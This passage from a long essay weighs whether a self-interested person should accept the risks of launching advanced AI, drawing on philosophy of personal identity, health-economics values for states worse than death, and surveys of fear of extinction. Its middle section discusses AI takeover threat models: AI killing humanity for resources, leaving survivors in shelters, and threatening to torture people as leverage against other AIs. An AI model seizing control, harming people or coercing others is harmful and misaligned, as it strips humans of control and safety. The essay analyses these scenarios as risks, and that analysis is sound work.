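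### Glannon's argument against long lives

Glannon (2002), in *Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives*, argued that living significantly longer than people do today would be undesirable. A person's earlier and later mental states would have too few links between them, which would weaken the grounds for calling her the same person and her reasons to care about her future self. Harris (2002), in *A Response to Walter Glannon*, summarised Glannon's view as the claim that extending people's biological lives would not correspondingly extend their psychological lives. Glannon also raised a separate worry that longer lives might lower everyone's quality of life.

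If Glannon's premises are right, the extra centuries would be worth little to a 40-year-old now, but it doesn't follow that they would be bad for her. If the woman of 500 is effectively someone else, her existence harms the 40-year-old no more than a stranger's does. The 40-year-old would also always have a reason to want another year, because at 200 she would be as close to herself at 201 as she now is to herself at 41.

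Greene (2017) also replies, in *Value in Very Long Lives*, that on most theories of identity a person can forget her distant past and still be the same person, because a chain of memories preserves her identity. Only a theory that required direct memories would rule this out. The philosopher David Lewis thought that a man who lived as long as Methuselah might be many people whose lives overlapped. On that view, the 40-year-old would be risking her own life mostly for the benefit of her successors.

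But Lewis also counted direct psychological links other than memory, and a woman might keep her sense of humour, her love of music and her stubbornness for centuries after forgetting where she got them. Medicine that could stop ageing might also be able to protect her memory. So 2% a year might be too high a rate of change for her, and she might have some choice over the rate.

### Monks who do not believe in a lasting self

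Surveys can test whether people who feel less connected to their future selves mind death less. *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* (Wilkinson, 2023) describes a study in which Shaun Nichols and colleagues questioned more than 500 people, including Americans, Hindus in India, lay Buddhists in India and Bhutan, and Tibetan Buddhist monks. The researchers asked how connected each person felt to their future self in a week, a year and five years. The Americans felt strongly connected, though less so over longer periods, while the monks felt very little connection. The monks also said their disbelief in a lasting self helped them cope with the fear of death.

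The researchers expected the monks to fear death less, but found no overall difference between them and the other participants. The monks were more likely than any other group to say that the destruction of the self frightened them. Wilkinson suggests that meditating on death might make monks more anxious about it, or that fear might not respond to reasons. He also suggests that people may mainly fear losing the near future, to which they are still closely connected. Parfit seems to have expected something similar. *So It Goes* quotes a passage in which he lists "the fear not of near but of distant death" among the attitudes his view loosens.

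Someone who felt like the monks might gamble very cautiously, because she would dread dying this year as much as anybody does and might have little interest in a prize that mostly arrives after 2100. But the monks did value extra life for themselves. When Nichols and colleagues asked participants whether they would give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer, the monks were less willing than any other group. We can't tell from the study how fast concern would fade over centuries, because its questions about connection stopped at five years.

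### What other people could carry on

Parfit found his view consoling. When he believed that identity was what mattered, his life seemed like a glass tunnel that he moved through faster every year, with darkness at the end. When he changed his mind, the walls disappeared. He felt closer to other people, cared less about the rest of his own life, and thought his death less bad. He now described his death as the fact that, after a certain time, no experiences would be connected in certain direct ways to his present ones.

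Altshuler builds on this redescription to argue that people survive faintly in the traces they leave. If the argument succeeds, the extinction penalty $E$ is above zero even for someone who has no projects that need a future.

The amount is probably tiny, though. If everything other people carried on amounted to one per cent of her ordinary connection to herself, and lasted fifty years, the 40-year-old would lose the equivalent of an extra six months through extinction. Anyone who thinks she would hardly survive as a forgetful 900-year-old should also doubt that she survives in a great-grandchild's half-remembered anecdote.

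The greater concern for others that Parfit reported does not add to $E$, because it gave him a reason to protect other people but did not make their deaths a loss to him. It still weakens the case for deciding purely by self-interest. If the difference between a person's own later life and other people's lives is less deep than she thought, it is harder to see why she should risk all of their lives to prolong hers.

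Parfit found a second consolation in the reality of the past. When the novelist Joyce Carol Oates lost her husband, Parfit wrote to her that the dead are not less real because they aren't real now, just as people in New Zealand are not less real because they aren't here. On this view, a person near death can take as much comfort in her past as she once took in her future. Her past would be just as real if humanity ended with her.

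### Johnston's claim that good people survive

Mark Johnston, who compared the need for a human future to a Ponzi scheme, also argues in *Surviving Death* (2010) that ordinary death need not be the end of a person. He claims that good people literally live on in the "onward rush" of humankind, a phrase he takes from John Stuart Mill. The publisher's description reads, "Every time a baby is born a good person acquires a new face."

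Luper's *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death* explains Johnston's view that there are no lasting selves. On this view, a lasting self is an illusion, like the moving gangsters that a viewer's brain constructs from a film's rapid series of still pictures. Persons do exist, but which future person someone will be depends on whose future interests she treats as her own, rather than on any natural fact. Most people treat only the interests of the person who will wake up in their bed tomorrow this way, so they end when that body dies. An extremely good person gives everyone's interests the same weight as her own, so she continues in everyone who outlives her.

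If Johnston is right, an extremely good person survives every ordinary death, and only the end of humanity can kill her. Her extinction penalty could be as long as the whole human future. She would also have no selfish reason to want 1,400 extra years in her present body, because she would live on without them.

On Johnston's view, a self-interested person ends with her body because she cares mainly about her own future, so human extinction deprives her of no further survival. Trying to become good in order to live on would not help, because if she helped others for that reason, she would still be putting herself first. Belshaw (2010) explains in a review of Johnston's book *Surviving Death* that Johnston regards survival as a welcome side effect of goodness, not its purpose.

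Luper also points out that few people would qualify. Someone who loves her family and friends, serves her community and helps strangers in trouble is still not completely impartial, so she would share the fate of the wicked. He thinks death would remain a great harm even to good people. They would see that dying tomorrow was against their interests, and they would worry as much about the early deaths of others.

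Johnston's theory is hard to accept. Treating a stranger's interests as your own seems to be a way of caring about him, not of becoming him, since you still won't feel his toothache. Johnston compares identity to colour, which depends partly on how people respond to surfaces. But those responses come from people who can see the surface, and a dead person can't respond to anything.

### Whether a very long life would go stale

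Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a person who lived long enough would find life unbearable. His example was Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a Karel Čapek play, who has become bored with everything at age 342. Williams distinguished desires that depend on staying alive, such as wanting a tooth fixed, from "categorical" desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive. Wanting to finish a novel or see a child grow up can be categorical.

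Williams thought that having a character means being disposed to enjoy a limited range of things. If the 40-year-old keeps her character, she will eventually have done all of them, and her categorical desires will run out, which will happen sooner the less she changes. If she escapes boredom by turning into someone with new tastes and no memory of her old life, the life ahead will no longer satisfy the aims that make her want to live now. She therefore has less reason today to take the gamble for her later self's sake the more she expects to change.

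As Greene notes, the argument doesn't depend on living forever. It would apply to any life long enough to use up what a person can enjoy, and Čapek's heroine gave up before she was 350, a quarter of the way to 1,400. But nobody knows how long it would take a person to run out of things to enjoy. Nagel could not imagine ever becoming bored with life, and wondered whether Williams was more easily bored than he was.

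Greene's main reply is that boredom comes from remembering repetitions, not from the repetitions themselves. A diner who has forgotten an earlier visit to a restaurant can find the same dish exciting. Greene therefore recommends memories like ours, which are accurate about the recent past and fade slowly. With such memories, a person's character could stay constant while old pleasures became new again. He also points out that doctors treat depression by altering the brain, and nobody thinks the patient has become somebody else. Future medicine might treat boredom with life in the same way.

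Fading memory solves Williams's problem, but it also removes direct links between the 40-year-old and her later self. That loss matters less if character counts for more than memory.

Even if she grew bored with life as Elina Makropulos did, the gamble would keep most of its appeal. If she enjoyed life until 342 and then ended it painlessly, a successful launch would give her about 270 expected years instead of 1,400. Her acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 85%, assuming that she cared equally about all those years. Boredom would lower her acceptable risk much further only if it came within a few decades or if she had no way to end her life.

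Scheffler's objection to immortality concerns value more than boredom. In the third of his lectures on the afterlife, he argued that people value things against a background of limited time. He thought that immortal beings would have no real idea of loss, illness, harm or danger, and so could not value health, safety or benefit as we do, and that even their decisions would lose their point. Greene quotes a similar thought from Richard Wollheim, who expected immortals to stop asking whether to do one thing or another and ask only which to do first, so that weather reports would become immensely important.

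Scheffler therefore holds that people need both to die and to have others live on after them. His claim about immortality does not apply to people who live 1,400 years on average, because they would all still die eventually. At a yearly risk of death of 0.07%, half of them would die within about 970 years. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries face the same yearly risk now, and they have no trouble understanding loss or danger.

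The winner's time might still feel less scarce, because her life expectancy would be 1,400 years on every birthday and she would not face old age. That would probably change how people planned careers and families. But much of what makes time scarce has nothing to do with death. Children grow up, friends move away, and a woman who puts off learning the cello for two centuries misses two centuries of playing it. Niko Kolodny, commenting on the lectures, observed that small children care intensely about their parents' attention and about learning new skills, although they have little grasp of their own mortality.

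## AI catastrophes that could be worse than death for those who survive

Bostrom counts a failed launch as zero further years of life for the 40-year-old. His calculations leave out catastrophes that would keep her alive in conditions so bad that she would be better off dead, an outcome that would count as less than zero.

Several LessWrong readers of the paper objected to this omission. One thought it was deliberate, because Bostrom sets aside considerations he calls "arcane". But his arcane topics are things like simulation theory, aliens and digital minds, and the fear of being ruled forever by political enemies doesn't depend on such exotic ideas.

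### Measuring lives worth less than nothing

Health economists assign numbers to bad lives so that health services can compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. Full health is 1 and being dead is 0. To value a state in between, interviewers use the time trade-off method, asking people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. If eight healthy years seem as good as ten years with a bad back, a year with the bad back is worth 0.8.

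The question stops working for someone who would rather die immediately than live through the ten years. According to *Time trade-off*, a paper on variants of the method, researchers then need a separate procedure, because nobody can trade a negative number of years. The usual solution is to put ten healthy years in front of the bad ones. *Estimating an EQ-5D-3L Value Set for Romania Using Time Trade-Off* gives the formula. If $n$ healthy years followed by death seem as good as ten healthy years followed by ten in the bad state, the value of the state is

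$$v=\frac{n-10}{10}.$$

Someone who would give up six of the ten healthy years to avoid the bad decade answers 4, which gives a score of −0.6. Someone who would give up all ten scores −1, the lowest score the method allows. A decade of torture therefore scores the same as any other state that people would give up all ten healthy years to avoid.

*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* had 1,200 adults each value ten states this way. The EQ-5D is a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The worst possible set of answers had a value of −0.567, so a year in that state cancels out nearly seven months of full health. The number depends a good deal on the method, since an earlier study of people in England put the same state at −0.285. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, applied the new values to a national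 survey and found that 1.2% of adults scored below zero. The survey left out people in care homes and other institutions, so the true share is probably higher.

Whether people judge a state worse than being dead also depends on their circumstances. In *Does context matter?*, British respondents valued 12% of health states as worse than being dead when given no further information, and 25% when they imagined having three months to live and little support.

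People who are already ill also say that some conditions are worse than death. Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern asked 180 seriously ill patients aged 60 or over in a Philadelphia hospital to compare various conditions with death. About 70% rated incontinence, dependence on a breathing machine and being unable to leave bed as equal to or worse than death, and about 60% said the same of constant confusion, according to Advisory Board's *What's worse than death?* (2016). But more than three-quarters thought that being at home all day, or in moderate pain all the time, was better than being dead, according to Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?*

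In *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania research centre CHIBE, Rubin warns against taking these answers literally. Most of the patients were not in the conditions they rated, and people often adapt to things they expected to find intolerable. Advisory Board mentions a 2004 study in which most healthy people said they would refuse treatment that prolonged a life of poor quality, while dying people with such lives almost unanimously wanted any treatment that would give them even a few more days. Swedish researchers found a similar gap among 6,611 people aged 65 and over. The older British values put 1.8% of them below zero, but 46% of that group called their lives at least quite satisfactory.

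Most people agree that a life can be worse than death, but they are bad at judging which lives are that bad without having lived them. Someone trying to imagine life after an AI catastrophe has even less information than a patient trying to imagine life with a feeding tube.

### Whether AI that took control would kill people

If AI systems seized power, people could suffer a fate worse than death only if the AI left some of them alive, which Yudkowsky and Soares think very unlikely. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", because a superintelligence would use up the Earth's resources for some purpose of its own. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. They argue that the chance of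 a brilliant doctor saving the friend but leaving him paralysed from the neck down is hardly a reason to drink it.

People could also get in the AI's way by building a rival superintelligence. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that taking people apart for materials would be easier than watching all of them closely enough to prevent this.

An AI that took over might let people survive because it would give up almost nothing by doing so. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even slightly would accept that. It might also spare them because somebody else, such as an alien civilisation it met later, would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt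 thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have a motive of this kind.

A slight motive might not be enough, however. An impatient AI might not accept a month's delay, and several AIs racing one another to expand might not be able to afford it. A weak motive would also do little to protect people during the takeover itself, when killing large numbers of them might make success more likely. Greenblatt's guesses for what would happen if AI took control come out like this:

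| Cause | Chance that it wipes out humanity |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| AI that actively wants people dead | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |

That puts the chance of extinction at roughly 25%. He expects about a third of people to die in the other cases, so the average person would have about an even chance of surviving a takeover.

These figures are Greenblatt's own guesses multiplied together, in notes he calls low-effort on a topic he calls "very speculative". One reader agreed with the form of the argument but put the chance that AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. No observation of any existing system could settle which of them is right. The figures also count some fates worse than death as deaths, because Greenblatt's definition of death includes an AI rewiring people's brains without their consent, if they would consider that at least as bad as dying.

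If half of humanity survived an AI takeover and could expect forty ordinary years, a 20% risk of takeover would be no worse for the 40-year-old than a 10% risk of death. But survivors' lives might be nothing like their old ones. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a slight wish to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter. Judging by the hospital patients, most people would find life in a decent shelter better than death, though possibly not if they had to stay there for centuries.

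### Powerless people and permanent tyrants

People could lose control of their world without any AI attacking them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how competition could push firms and governments to rely on AI until human wishes no longer affected how society ran, even if every system did what its user intended. This would be a disaster for humanity's self-government, but it is much less clear that it would be a disaster for the 40-year-old, who has very little control over society now. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a version in which people are safe and comfortable but have nothing useful left to do, because AI does everything better. She might find that depressing, but few people with food, friends and good health would be better off dead.

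Tyranny is a more serious danger. One of the LessWrong critics thought powerful people were becoming more likely every day to succeed in making AI obey them, and then use it to dominate everyone else forever. In *Discussion Thread*, an online debate about reducing extinction risk, one participant argued that, judging by recent models, aligning AI is technically easy but governing it is hard, so governments or companies might use obedient AI to lock humanity into a dystopia. If so, safety research could make such a dystopia more likely by removing the chance that the AI would disobey.

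Another reader on LessWrong doubted that such rulers would treat people badly. Tyrants in the past needed slaves and soldiers, but once machines do every job better than people, forced labour brings no profit. A mostly selfish ruler could keep billions of people in luxury for a trivial share of his wealth. The critic replied that the powerful also enjoy dominating people, and that history has plenty of examples. Both points seem right, and they suggest that subjects would mostly live tolerable lives at the mercy of whoever was in charge. The people in most danger would be those a ruler had some reason to hate. The usual ways that tyrannies end would also disappear, because an AI police force would never mutiny and medicine could keep the ruler from dying.

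For a self-interested person, a very long life under a tyrant could still be a good result. If each year were half as good as a year now, 1,400 of them would be worth 700 ordinary years, far more than the 40 she would have without a launch. But if each year were slightly worse than being dead, 1,400 of them would be a catastrophe for her. Because a longer life increases the gain or the loss, whether life under the tyrant is worth living matters more than how free it is.

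### Suffering as a by-product or a threat

Researchers use the term s-risks, short for suffering risks, for futures that contain far more suffering than all of history so far. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of trillions of artificial minds that do computing work under terrible conditions because this is efficient. Such a future might be far worse for the world than extinction. But the suffering belongs to the artificial minds, so a purely self-interested woman of 40 would disregard it, just as she disregards the happiness of people not yet born. It would matter to her only if one of the suffering minds were hers, for instance if an AI had scanned her brain and run it as a program.

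An AI that did not care about people would have little reason to make them suffer for long. Humans would be inefficient workers, and it would sooner let them die. An AI that cared about people in the wrong way is more worrying. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that simulates crude copies of humans praising its work around the clock. Greenblatt thinks AI might end up with strange preferences about humans because they feature so heavily in its training. But he thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the treatment of the people now alive.

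Even an AI with no interest in people can have a motive to hurt them if it is in conflict with another AI. Suppose one powerful AI cares about human welfare and another wants something from it. The second could threaten to torture people unless the first gives in, and if the first refused, the second might carry out the threat so that others would believe its future threats. Redwood Research's notes list such threats among the possible reasons to harm humans. Greenblatt expects that they would probably lead to outcomes worse than death, though he considers active hostility of any kind unlikely.

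Two very capable systems would also have strong reasons to avoid a fight that left both worse off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on the dangers of many AI systems interacting, lists help with cooperation as one benefit of such systems, though it mostly leaves the benefits aside. Human kidnappers usually would rather collect a ransom than kill the hostage, but they sometimes kill the hostage. Nobody knows how often advanced AI systems would fail to reach a deal, and none of these writers estimates the probability that the 40-year-old would end up as a hostage.

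### Adding a worse-than-death outcome to the gamble

Let $s$ be the probability that a launch leaves her in a fate worse than death, and suppose the fate is as bad for her as $W$ years of good life are good. Let $x$ now be the probability that the launch simply kills her. It succeeds with probability $1-x-s$. With $L_0 = 40$ years if nobody launches and $L_1 = 1{,}400$ if a launch succeeds, launching is better for her only if

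$$(1-x-s)L_1-sW>L_0\quad\Rightarrow\quad x<1-s-\frac{L_0+sW}{L_1}.$$

If $s$ is zero, this gives Bostrom's 97%. The table shows the limit on $x$ for fates of different severity.

| The fate | $W$ | Limit on $x$ if $s$ is 1% | Limit on $x$ if $s$ is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty years in the worst British health state | 23 | 96% | 87% |
| 1,400 years at −1 | 1,400 | 95% | 77% |
| 1,400 years, each ten times as bad | 14,000 | 86% | She should refuse at any $x$ |

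Each percentage point of $s$ lowers the limit by $1 + W/L_1$ points. A one-point risk of the terrible fate is therefore as bad as a two-point risk of death if $W$ is 1,400, and as bad as an eleven-point risk if $W$ is 14,000. A fate that lasts no longer than an ordinary life hardly changes the result, because the possible gain is so much bigger than the loss.

A smaller benefit makes her more cautious. If a successful launch would give her only 20 extra years, her limit is 33% with no risk of such a fate. A 10% chance of sixty years at −1 lowers that limit to 13%.

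There is no good evidence for either $s$ or $W$. If AI had a 20% chance of taking control and she had a one-in-twenty chance of a terrible fate when it did, $s$ would be 1%, but both of those probabilities are invented. The health scale stops at −1 because of how interviewers ask the question, so it can't be used to judge whether a year could be ten times as bad as that. With a large enough $W$, even a tiny $s$ would make the gamble a bad one. If $s$ were one in a thousand, a $W$ of about 1.4 million years would be enough, even with no risk of death.

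A defender of the gamble can answer that years after a successful launch might be ten times as good as years now, as Bostrom allows. A successful launch is then worth 14,000 ordinary years, and her limit rises again, to 80% with $W$ at 14,000 and $s$ at 10%. This answer works if the best possible years are as good as the worst are bad, which many people doubt. Few would accept an hour of the worst torture in return for an hour of the greatest joy, and a person who refuses that trade should give the terrible fates extra weight.

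These fates can also change the case for waiting. Suppose safety research turned an AI with a 50% chance of killing everyone into one with a 20% chance of killing everyone and a 5% chance of keeping them in torment, because it now cared about people in a distorted way. If $W$ is 1,400, the change raises the value of a launch to her from 700 years to 980. If $W$ is 14,000, the change lowers it to 350. So extra safety is worth waiting for only if it does not replace too many quick deaths with worse outcomes.

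### Whether she could choose to die instead

If a survivor could end her life, no fate would be much worse than death for her. Suppose she endured five years at −1, hoping for something better, and then ended her life. $W$ would be 5, and with $s$ at 10% her limit on $x$ would be 87%. Adding the 10% back gives 97%, the same total she would accept if every failure killed her immediately.

Many survivors could probably escape by dying, but the worst fates are the most likely to prevent this. An AI might stop hostages from dying because they are useful only while alive, and it might do the same to people it kept for other reasons. An AI that changed someone's desires might leave her unable to want death, and one that ran her mind as a program could restart it at any time.

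Legal access to an assisted death already depends on other people. According to *Exploring attitudes toward physician-assisted death in patients with life-limiting illnesses* (Hizo-Abes, Siegel and Schreier, 2018), Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that competent adults suffering intolerably from a grievous and incurable condition have a right to a doctor's help in dying. A person who is confused all the time, a condition that most of the Philadelphia patients rated as no better than death, may no longer be competent to ask, and a tyrant would not have to grant the right to anyone.

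People also cling to life in conditions they once thought unbearable, as the dying patients in the 2004 study did. If they do so because their lives are still worth living, then people overestimate how many fates are worse than death, and $s$ should be smaller. If they do so out of fear or habit, the option of dying protects them less than it seems to, because they would not use it.

### What she risks by refusing

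Refusing the gamble would not protect her from terrible suffering. *How to define and quantify a bad death in palliative home care?* reports that, of 16,586 Canadians, a third had at least one sign of a bad death, and 9% had horrible or excruciating pain that medication did not control. These experiences are awful but usually brief. If she refused and had a one-in-three chance of spending her last year at −1, she would lose, on average, the equivalent of about eight months of good life out of the forty years she expects.

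She could also end up under a tyranny that used ordinary technology, or AI well short of superintelligence. But without medicine that stops ageing, she could not live under it for much longer than a normal lifespan. Suppose refusing carried a 10% chance of forty years at −1 instead of forty good ones. Refusing would then be worth 32 years to her, and with $s$ at 10% and $W$ at 1,400, her limit on $x$ would rise only from 77% to 78%.

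The reply is much stronger if refusing only means that somebody else launches later. In that case she might face the same long-lasting fates either way. If the probability of such a fate is $r$ when she refuses, launching is better for her when

$$x<1-s-\frac{(1-r)L_0+(s-r)W}{L_1}.$$

Her choice now depends mostly on the difference between $s$ and $r$. With $W$ at 14,000 and $s$ at 10%, she should refuse at any $x$ if $r$ is zero. She should accept an $x$ of up to 37% if $r$ is 5%, and up to 87% if $r$ is 10%. A woman who fears that a dictatorship will build superintelligence if her own country doesn't could therefore have a selfish reason to accept a launch that she would otherwise reject. The same reasoning would lead citizens of the other country to accept a launch of their own, and if both sides hurried as a result, both could end up with a higher $x$ and a higher $s$ than if neither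 had hurried.

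## How people fare when they expect humanity to end

Scheffler predicted that people who knew humanity would soon end would lose motivation for much of what they do. Researchers have never observed such people, so the evidence comes from groups whose situations are only partly similar: players of an online game who knew the date their virtual world would shut down, teenagers who feared nuclear war, young adults who came to believe that climate change dooms humanity, and the many people who now think AI might kill everyone.

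Living in fear of human extinction can make a person's life worse for as long as the fear lasts. The same evidence bears on this harm, which a self-interested person should count even if extinction never happens.

### A game world with a known end date

In December 2011 the Korean company XLGames opened an eleven-week trial of ArcheAge, an online fantasy game in which players fight, trade, farm and build houses. At the end the company deleted every character and everything the players owned. Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017), in *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, analysed 275 million records of what 81,174 players did before the deletion. Their title contradicts a saying they credit to Martin Luther, that he would plant his apple tree even if he knew the world would go to pieces tomorrow.

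Overall, the players carried on much as before. Their weekly totals of fighting, trading and building did not change sharply, and they did not rush to spend money that was about to become worthless. The game treats killing a member of one's own race as murder and punishes it. Murders became more common relative to permitted killings towards the end, but only 334 players committed one in the last two weeks. Chat within players' own groups stayed as cheerful as before or became more so.

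Kang and colleagues found changes when they compared each player's last day with that player's own habits. They counted an activity as unusual if it was more than two standard deviations from the player's average. The activities most likely to fall unusually low were gaining levels, changing abilities and completing quests, which mostly serve to make a character stronger for later. Players sent more messages, formed more parties and exchanged more items. They also made more items, probably because they no longer cared if an attempt failed. Scheffler would expect roughly this pattern, since he thinks distant goals depend on the future more than friendship does. Timmerman would recommend it, because the players replaced activities that had lost their point with others that hadn't.

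Kang and colleagues then compared players who quit before the end, while the game world continued, with players who stayed until it was deleted. This is close to comparing dying alone with dying with everyone else. Among the players who did something unusual on their last day, 6,242 had quit and 3,150 had stayed. In both groups, gaining levels and changing abilities were the activities most likely to collapse. Players seem to have stopped improving their characters mainly because the characters had no future, whether or not the game world would continue.

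The groups did differ in other ways. Killing other players ranked sixth among the activities that surged for players who quit, but 48th for those who stayed. The researchers think the quitters had lost their attachment to the game. Founding a guild, which makes sense only if other people will keep it going, was among the ten activities most likely to collapse for the stayers but not for the quitters. In another analysis, of which changes tended to occur together, the stayers cut back on 28 kinds of activity and the quitters on only four. That gives Scheffler some support, because the end of the game world seems to have discouraged a wider range of activities than quitting did.

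The quitters chose to leave, though, probably out of boredom, so they are a poor model for people who die against their will. Players also knew that ArcheAge itself would survive, because XLGames had already run three such trials and planned to release the game. And the clearest results describe a single last day of play, whereas the people in Scheffler's infertility scenario have decades left to live.

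### Fear of nuclear war and mental health

In the weeks before the Gulf War of January 1991, 1,518 Finnish teenagers at ten high schools filled in a questionnaire that included how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks. In *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*, Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004) analysed the answers of 626 who had agreed to a follow-up five years later. They left out 23 who had used mental health services by 1991.

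Among those who had feared nuclear war at least once a week, 42% now had enough symptoms to suggest a common mental disorder, such as depression or anxiety, compared with 24% of those who had never feared it. After the researchers adjusted for a general tendency to be anxious and for immature ways of coping with stress, the frequent worriers still had about twice the odds of a disorder. Teenagers who had worried less than weekly had somewhat higher odds than those who had never worried, but that difference could have been due to chance.

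Most studies of this kind survey people only once, so they cannot show whether fear makes people ill or illness makes them fearful. In the Finnish study the fear came first, but Poikolainen and colleagues grant that the fear may have been an early sign of a vulnerability that would have led to illness anyway. They also measured fear only once, at a tense moment, and did not ask what the teenagers were afraid of. A teenager who fears nuclear war may be afraid of her own death or her parents' deaths, and not of human extinction.

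Evidence from Germany suggests that personal danger accounts for much of the distress. Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022), in *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, surveyed 3,091 adults in March 2022, about three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Greater fear of nuclear war was associated with higher odds of probable depression (odds ratio 1.22), as was greater fear of conventional war (1.25). A conventional war would not end humanity, so if dismay at extinction caused much of the distress, the ratio for nuclear war should have been clearly higher. Because this was a single survey, it can't show whether fear of war contributes to depression or depressed people find every threat more frightening.

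Fear also moves some people to act. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022*, a survey of Czech university students, reports that nearly a quarter had begun preparing for a nuclear accident, for example by stockpiling food or finding the nearest bomb shelter. People who do this are trying to save themselves and have not become apathetic like the people in P. D. James's novel.

### Saving less for a future that may not come

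Schell conceded in 1982 that nobody could prove the nuclear threat had changed how people lived. The economist Joel Slemrod thought he had found a sign of it in how much Americans saved. He reasoned that people who expect a catastrophe have less reason to save. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), he added a measure of the perceived threat to a standard equation for predicting saving. In the published version, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he tried several such measures, including one based on the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets closer to midnight when it thinks the danger has grown. The estimated effect was large and statistically significant, but he did not regard the tests as conclusive.

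Slemrod then compared 19 rich countries, using data from 1981 to 1984, in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990). Where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10% higher, the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower, holding other influences on saving constant.

Fear is unlikely to have had so large a direct effect. If the 10% means one extra person in ten, and only those people saved less, each would have to cut their saving by 41% of their income, assuming they earned average incomes. More likely, countries where people expected war also differed in ways that Slemrod's equation missed, but 19 countries are too few to tell.

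Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used American telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving money, and planned to save less, even after the researchers accounted for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. A gloomy temperament could still explain part of this, since it might make someone both expect war and save less.

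Even if fear reduces saving, people who save less aren't necessarily demoralized. A woman who expects an inherited disease to kill her at 50 also has little reason to save for old age, and she may be spending the money on holidays. Growiec and Prettner's selfish individual discounts the future for the same reason. The harm comes later, if the expectation was wrong. Someone who stopped saving in 1982 because she expected a nuclear war would have reached retirement short of money.

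### Young people who think humanity is doomed

Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021), in *Climate anxiety in children and young people*, surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries. They recruited participants from online panels without revealing the topic beforehand, and the campaign group Avaaz funded the work. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. 56% agreed that climate change made them think "humanity is doomed", and 39% that it made them hesitant to have children.

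These answers probably weren't meant literally enough to show that more than half of the sample already lived with something like the belief in Scheffler's thought experiments. Hickman and colleagues allowed only yes, no or prefer not to say as answers, so a passing thought counted the same as a settled conviction. "Doomed" could mean extinct or just facing a bad century. The question about daily life covered eating, sleeping, concentrating, work, school, relationships, having fun and more, and trouble with any one of them was enough for a yes.

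Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure mental health, and they describe climate anxiety as a rational response rather than an illness. They found that people with more negative thoughts about climate change were more likely to report harm to their daily lives. The correlation was 0.32, so one answer could account for about a tenth of the variation in the other. Some of that correlation may come from people who tend to answer yes to everything.

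The answers about children don't follow belief in doom closely from one country to the next:

| Country | "Humanity is doomed" | "I am hesitant to have children" |
|---|---|---|
| India | 74% | 41% |
| Philippines | 73% | 47% |
| Portugal | 62% | 37% |
| United States | 46% | 36% |
| Finland | 43% | 42% |
| Nigeria | 42% | 23% |

Finns were far less likely than Indians to think humanity doomed, but about as likely to hesitate to have children. Other obstacles may matter more. When UNFPA, the United Nations agency for reproductive health, asked more than 108,000 adults aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries what was keeping them from having children, the main answers were money and housing. People who hesitate because of the climate may also be worried about how their children would fare, rather than about themselves. Hesitating becomes a loss to the would-be parent if she wanted a family and goes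 without one.

Climate distress doesn't seem to fade quickly. In *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population*, young Australians scored 18.8 on a distress scale at first and 18.2 a year later, both in the middle of the range. They reported much stronger concern and worry than depression or hopelessness. A belief that mostly causes worry harms a person less than one that causes despair, but the harm may last for years.

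### Expecting extinction from AI

The share of people who expect AI to wipe out humanity depends on how pollsters ask. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 American registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In mid-September, after widely publicised warnings from insiders at AI companies, pollsters for POLITICO asked 2,064 American adults about the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 17% called the risk almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate.

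Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Asking about a specific threat can inflate the fear being measured. In an earlier YouGov poll, Americans expressed more concern about several specific causes of extinction, including AI, than about extinction in general, even though extinction is at least as likely as any one of its causes.

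Politics affects the answers too. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among American liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. A person's answer may partly express political loyalty.

AI researchers give lower figures than many of these headlines suggest. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with those given by the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, whose median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend, so they were not a typical group.

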